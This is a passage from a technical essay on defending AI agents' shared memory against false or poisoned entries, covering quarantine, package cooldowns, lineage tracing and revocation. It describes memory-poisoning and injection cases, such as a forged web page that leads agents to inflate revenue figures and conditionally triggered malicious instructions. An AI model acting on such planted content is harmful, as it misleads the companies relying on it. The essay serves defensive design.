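Repeating the observation is the equivalent of rebuilding for a shared note. For example, someone outside the company that reported Stripe's response code could test it. Another signature from someone who had only read the note would add no evidence that the note is correct.

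### When a trusted agent has been deceived

The same thing can happen to an agent without anyone breaking into its systems. Suppose Acme's documentation agent reads a forged web page about a new accounting rule that requires companies to count orders as soon as customers place them. The agent changes the revenue query to match, lists the page as a source, and signs the file with its own key. A second agent reads the same page and confirms the change, so the file becomes machine-confirmed. If a busy manager also approves it, it becomes human-reviewed. Every agent that then runs the new query gets an inflated figure, and the attester approves it each time.

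Accurate records can show which agent wrote a file, when and from what source, and that nobody tampered with it afterwards, but the file's contents may still be wrong. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026), a draft standard for signed records of what agents have done, explicitly states that its receipts do not claim that the agent was correct or safe, or that the information it received was true.

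The source list can still help a careful reviewer, who may wonder why a company rule rests on an unfamiliar website. But this works only if the list is complete, and in this example the agent writes it. A forged page could include an instruction to cite the company's real revenue policy instead. The list would be more reliable if the software around the agent recorded every page and file the agent opened and signed the record with a key the model can't reach. SLSA's Level 3 protects builds with a similar separation. The record would include the forged page, along with many irrelevant ones.

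Acme could then have its software reject any change to the revenue query unless the finance department had signed the policy behind it. This check would have blocked the forged rule even if the agents believed it. It would not catch a mistake in the policy itself, and it wouldn't work for a note about Stripe, because an Acme department's signature can't establish how another company's service behaves.

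## Holding back and withdrawing imported knowledge

Signatures and accurate records would not have stopped the forged accounting rule at Acme, because two agents and a manager believed it. A company can also keep new knowledge out of ordinary use until someone has tested it, and withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells memory storage for agents, advises its customers to do both.

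### AWS's design for agent memory

AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* describes five levels of maturity. At the first level, agents share one memory and write to it without checks. At the fourth, software checks every write and read, and can quarantine bad entries across several agents. Companies at the fifth level also regularly attack their own systems to test the defences.

The design divides memory into namespaces, each with its own access rules. In an example from AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, each customer's preferences have their own namespace, while all support agents read a shared namespace of product knowledge. Separate namespaces limit how far a false entry can spread, but agents that do the same job often need the same one, so the false rule about sending invoices to the "billing partner" could still reach every agent in the accounts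 department.

Text enters memory from users, tools, other agents and the software's own summaries. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* recommends three checks for all of it. A program checks the format and length, a filter looks for prompt injection and banned subjects, and a final check compares the text with the current task. The software blocks clearly harmful text and queues doubtful text for a person to review, with a note of the agent, session, time and source.

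When an agent reads a sensitive entry, the software checks the entry's HMAC, a hash that also depends on a secret key. Someone who edits the entry directly in the database can't produce a matching HMAC without the key. The invoice rule would pass this check, because its text was already false when the software computed the HMAC.

The last part is an alert that AWS calls a circuit breaker. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, when a check finds that an agent has made something up, the software should flag every entry that agent wrote during the session. It should also alert the other agents in the workflow so they can discard what they have read. The rule doesn't flag any entry that a second agent has already based on the false one, so someone has to trace it.

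AWS gives no figures for how many attacks these recommendations stop. The closest test is by Unit 42, which built a travel assistant with another AWS product, Bedrock Agents, and gave each user a separate memory. Unit 42 still manipulated the memory through outside content, though the separation was meant to confine the damage to one user. The filters are also a weak point, as the false compliance policies showed.

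### Hold, test, then promote or reject

Quarantine has three stages. First, the software stores a new item where ordinary agents can't retrieve it. For example, cq's remote store withholds each unit until a person approves it. This is stronger than a warning label, which leaves the text where the model can read it.

Next, someone tests the item where it can do no damage, such as a sandbox with fake data and accounts. Running a skill can reveal problems that are hard to see in its text. *MaskClaw* (2026) describes a system that learns privacy skills for agents that operate apps. In one setting, 66 percent of candidate skills passed a strict check of their text, but only 13 percent passed a sandbox test, which also checked whether the agent asked for confirmation at the right time.

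Finally, the software or a person promotes the item to ordinary use or rejects it. *Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (2026) describes an app-testing system that treats a new procedure as tentative until it has succeeded in separate sessions, and demotes or disables it after repeated failures. This guards against procedures that succeed once by luck, but not against a harmful skill that works every time, like the Git hook.

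Promoting a lesson can take a lot of human work. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, compared rules for deciding which of 120 lessons from agents' past work to save. Their own rule, GovMem, gives less weight to reports that share a source, prompt or tool, and looks for counterevidence. It then saves the lesson, rejects it or sends it to a person.

| Rule | Lessons saved automatically | Bad lessons among them | Lessons sent to a person |
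|---|---|---|---|
| Count distinct sources and check the scope | 105 | 39 | 5 |
| Ask GPT-5.5 to judge | 72 | 7 | 45 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 83 |
| Review every lesson without independent support | 61 | 2 | 59 |

GovMem was the safest, but Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the much simpler rule in the last row was nearly as safe and needed less review. They also had people judge 133 lessons from public records of other coding agents. The reviewers found none safe to save automatically, not even the 11 that had passed an automatic check. Many of the 133 were routine program output or notes that made sense only for one task.

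### Waiting periods for software packages

Package managers, the programs that install software packages, have begun to offer a simpler hold. With a minimum release age, or cooldown, they ignore any version younger than a set age. Willison (2026) lists seven package managers that added or improved such a setting between September 2025 and February 2026, including npm and Python's pip. The setting relies on other people to examine the package during the wait.

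People find many malicious releases quickly. AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* lists five attacks between August 2025 and May 2026 that lasted from 30 minutes (TanStack) to just under a day. Holding back new releases would have helped even against packages with valid attestations, such as TanStack's.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks since 2018 that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day hold would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day hold would have kept out 40. The one-day hold would have let through releases of eslint-config-prettier from 2025, so AWS overstates its case in saying that waiting a day would have avoided all the recent attacks. Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at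 the University of Kansas, recommends an eight-day hold, based on GitHub's database of security advisories.

These figures cover only attacks that someone noticed, and they may not apply to skills. The malicious Paperclip skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks, so a seven-day hold would have ended two weeks too early. Protection also depends on the hold's settings. By default, pnpm 11 holds new versions for one day but installs a version still on hold if no older one fits.

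### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that the time until someone detects a bad item follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m days. This means that an undetected item is equally likely to be found on any given day, however long it has been online. If people remove items as soon as they detect them, a hold of H days avoids a share of

1 − e^(−H/m)

The mean times in this table are invented.

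| Mean time to detection | 1-day hold | 7-day hold | 30-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 day | 63% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 7 days | 13% | 63% | 99% |
| 21 days | 5% | 28% | 76% |

Real detection times are less regular than the formula assumes. With a median of 3.1 hours, the formula gives a mean of about 4.5 hours and predicts that a one-day hold avoids 99.5 percent of malicious releases. The actual share in Santos-Grueiro's collection was 88 percent, because a few releases lasted much longer than the rest. A company should therefore consider the slow cases when choosing the length of a hold.

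Honest mistakes take far longer to find. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) reports a median of 71 months between the release of a vulnerable npm package and the publication of the vulnerability. With that median, the formula implies that a 30-day hold would catch only about 1 percent of such flaws. A false note about a payment service is probably more like such a flaw than like malware, because it causes no trouble most of the time and nobody is searching for it. Waiting alone would catch few notes like this, so somebody has to test them during the hold.

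### What defeats a hold

A harmful item can appear safe throughout quarantine if it takes effect only under a rare condition. In March 2022, the developer of the npm package node-ipc added code that overwrote files only on computers with Russian or Belarusian IP addresses. According to JFrog's *N-Day Hijack*, detection took eight days. If a harmful instruction takes effect in one task out of a thousand, a hundred random test tasks have only about a 10 percent chance of triggering it. Testers can vary the date, location and user, and look for conditions in the text that have no obvious purpose. But the attacker chooses the condition and testers may miss it, so the software still has to check risky actions after the item is promoted.

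A commenter in a forum discussion of *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* pointed out that holds could also become less effective if everyone used them, since nobody would install a new release during the hold and notice the problem. Someone replied that security companies say they can detect malicious packages without waiting for victims, and that scanners already find a lot of malware on PyPI. The same person conceded that much of this malware is crude, so the scanners may do worse against better attacks.

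GitHub, which runs npm, supports the defenders' case. OpenSourceMalware's *npm prepublication malware scanning* quotes a GitHub engineer who wrote in April 2026 that the company scans every version of every npm package and has people confirm the detections. In July, GitHub moved this scan to before publication. But Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a hold assumes somebody else will notice the problem, and prefers to quarantine releases that show warning signs. Sonatype, which has a commercial interest in this, does accept a short hold as a safety net. The objection is stronger for shared notes, because if every company waited, a claim about Stripe would still be untested when the hold ended.

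Third, a hold delays urgent corrections. AWS advises users to search for packages with known security flaws and lift the hold only for those. Its sample script for npm then installs the newest version of each, which could itself be a malicious release published an hour earlier. Its Python script is safer because it installs a specific version that contains the fix. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a similar approach in a test feature of Cargo, the package manager for Rust. The user names an exact version, and Cargo records the choice.

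A withdrawal of shared knowledge can take effect immediately while the replacement text goes through quarantine. An agent without a note on a payment service can usually consult the documentation, which is better than following a false note. However, an attacker could send fake withdrawals to remove good notes, so the software has to check who sent each withdrawal and be able to reverse it.

### Finding what a bad entry left behind

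*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* notes that after someone deletes a bad entry, its content may survive in summaries, cached contexts and copied workflow notes. A lineage record, which lists the items an agent used to write each new one, can help find this surviving content.

| Item | Lineage |
|---|---|
| A: false note that Stripe refuses requests with code 200 | An outside source |
| B: correct note on how long to wait before retrying | A test by the company |
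| C: summary on handling payment errors | A and B |
| D: skill for writing checkout code | C |
| E: instructions for support staff on retries | B |

When the company withdraws A, the software looks for items that list A and finds C, then looks for items that list C and finds D. Nothing lists D, so the search ends. The software takes C and D out of use, rewrites C from B alone, and sends the new C through quarantine before anyone rebuilds D. It leaves B and E alone. Without the lineage, someone would have to notice that the checkout skill depends on the false claim, even though the skill might never mention code 200.

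*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this problem. The researchers gave an agent a secret code, had the software write a summary, and deleted the original record. A single question then recovered the code in 68 percent of cases in one test set and 64 percent in another. It never did so when the agent had not seen the code. When the researchers used recorded lineage to remove or rebuild the summaries, recovery fell to zero. The test was artificial, because the summaries copied the records word for word and the lineage was complete. But in another experiment, only separate parts of the code remained, which a search for the deleted text would not have found, and three small models still put the code back together in 62 to 99 percent of cases.

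Lineage is harder to record when a model writes the summary. The model may have read twenty entries and used only two, and listing all twenty as sources would cause many good items to be withdrawn. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore estimates how strongly each entry influenced the new one and ignores links below a threshold. In one of its examples, the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each later link is 0.7 times as strong as the one before. The fifth link then has a strength of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, so tracing would stop there with a threshold of 0.3. A lower threshold follows longer chains but also catches more entries that have little to do with the bad one.

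### Revoked entries that agents still follow

AWS's memory service marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, so that investigators can see what happened. This protects agents only if searches leave out the marked records. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five other memory systems by storing an old policy alongside its replacement. Graphiti returned the old policy even when it was marked as revoked, as did Mem0 with one setting changed. Both ranked the old policy above the new one, and agents then took an unsafe action in 43 percent of trials.

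Filtering out marked records reduced this to zero. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts reduced it only to 37 percent, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was outdated.

The paper's claim that no system enforces revocation by default is slightly too strong, since Mem0 normally filters out records marked as revoked. The bigger problem was that the systems often failed to mark them. When Shen and colleagues described the change of policy in ordinary text, three of the five systems never marked the old policy. Graphiti marked it in four of nine scenarios and Zep in six. A company should therefore withdraw an entry with an explicit command rather than a new note that the software has to interpret.

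### Removing the bad without losing the good

Researchers have only recently begun to measure recovery. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found that 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory offered any way to roll back changes, and that none reported how well recovery worked or what resources it required.

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (July 2026) poisoned the memories of agents in 24 configurations, then asked the agents to clean them up without telling them which entry was bad. The agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86 percent of cases, but they also kept all the good memories they were supposed to keep in only 56 percent. The surrounding software made a large difference. With GPT-5.5 as the model and A-MEM as the memory system, agents fully succeeded in 93 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 24 percent on Hermes.

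Deleting by source can be more reliable than asking the agent. *memorywire* (2026) reports that removing everything from untrusted sources was the best of seven methods in a test with 30 poisoned entries. This method removed even dormant entries, because it doesn't need to trigger them. However, it couldn't remove a harmful instruction within an otherwise legitimate entry from a trusted source, so the software sets such entries aside for a person.

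Reversible removal, like SafeEvolve's soft quarantine, limits the damage from false alarms. The method in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) weakens suspicious memories and later restores the ones that seem harmless. Without the restoring step, a health-records agent's accuracy fell to 67 percent, compared with 85 percent at the best setting.

A withdrawal also has to reach everyone who imported the item. GitHub sends malware alerts to developers whose projects use an affected software package. These alerts now cover eight package ecosystems, including npm and PyPI, according to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*. They don't cover marketplaces for agent skills, so a company with a copy of the malicious Paperclip skills would have had to learn that they were malicious some other way.
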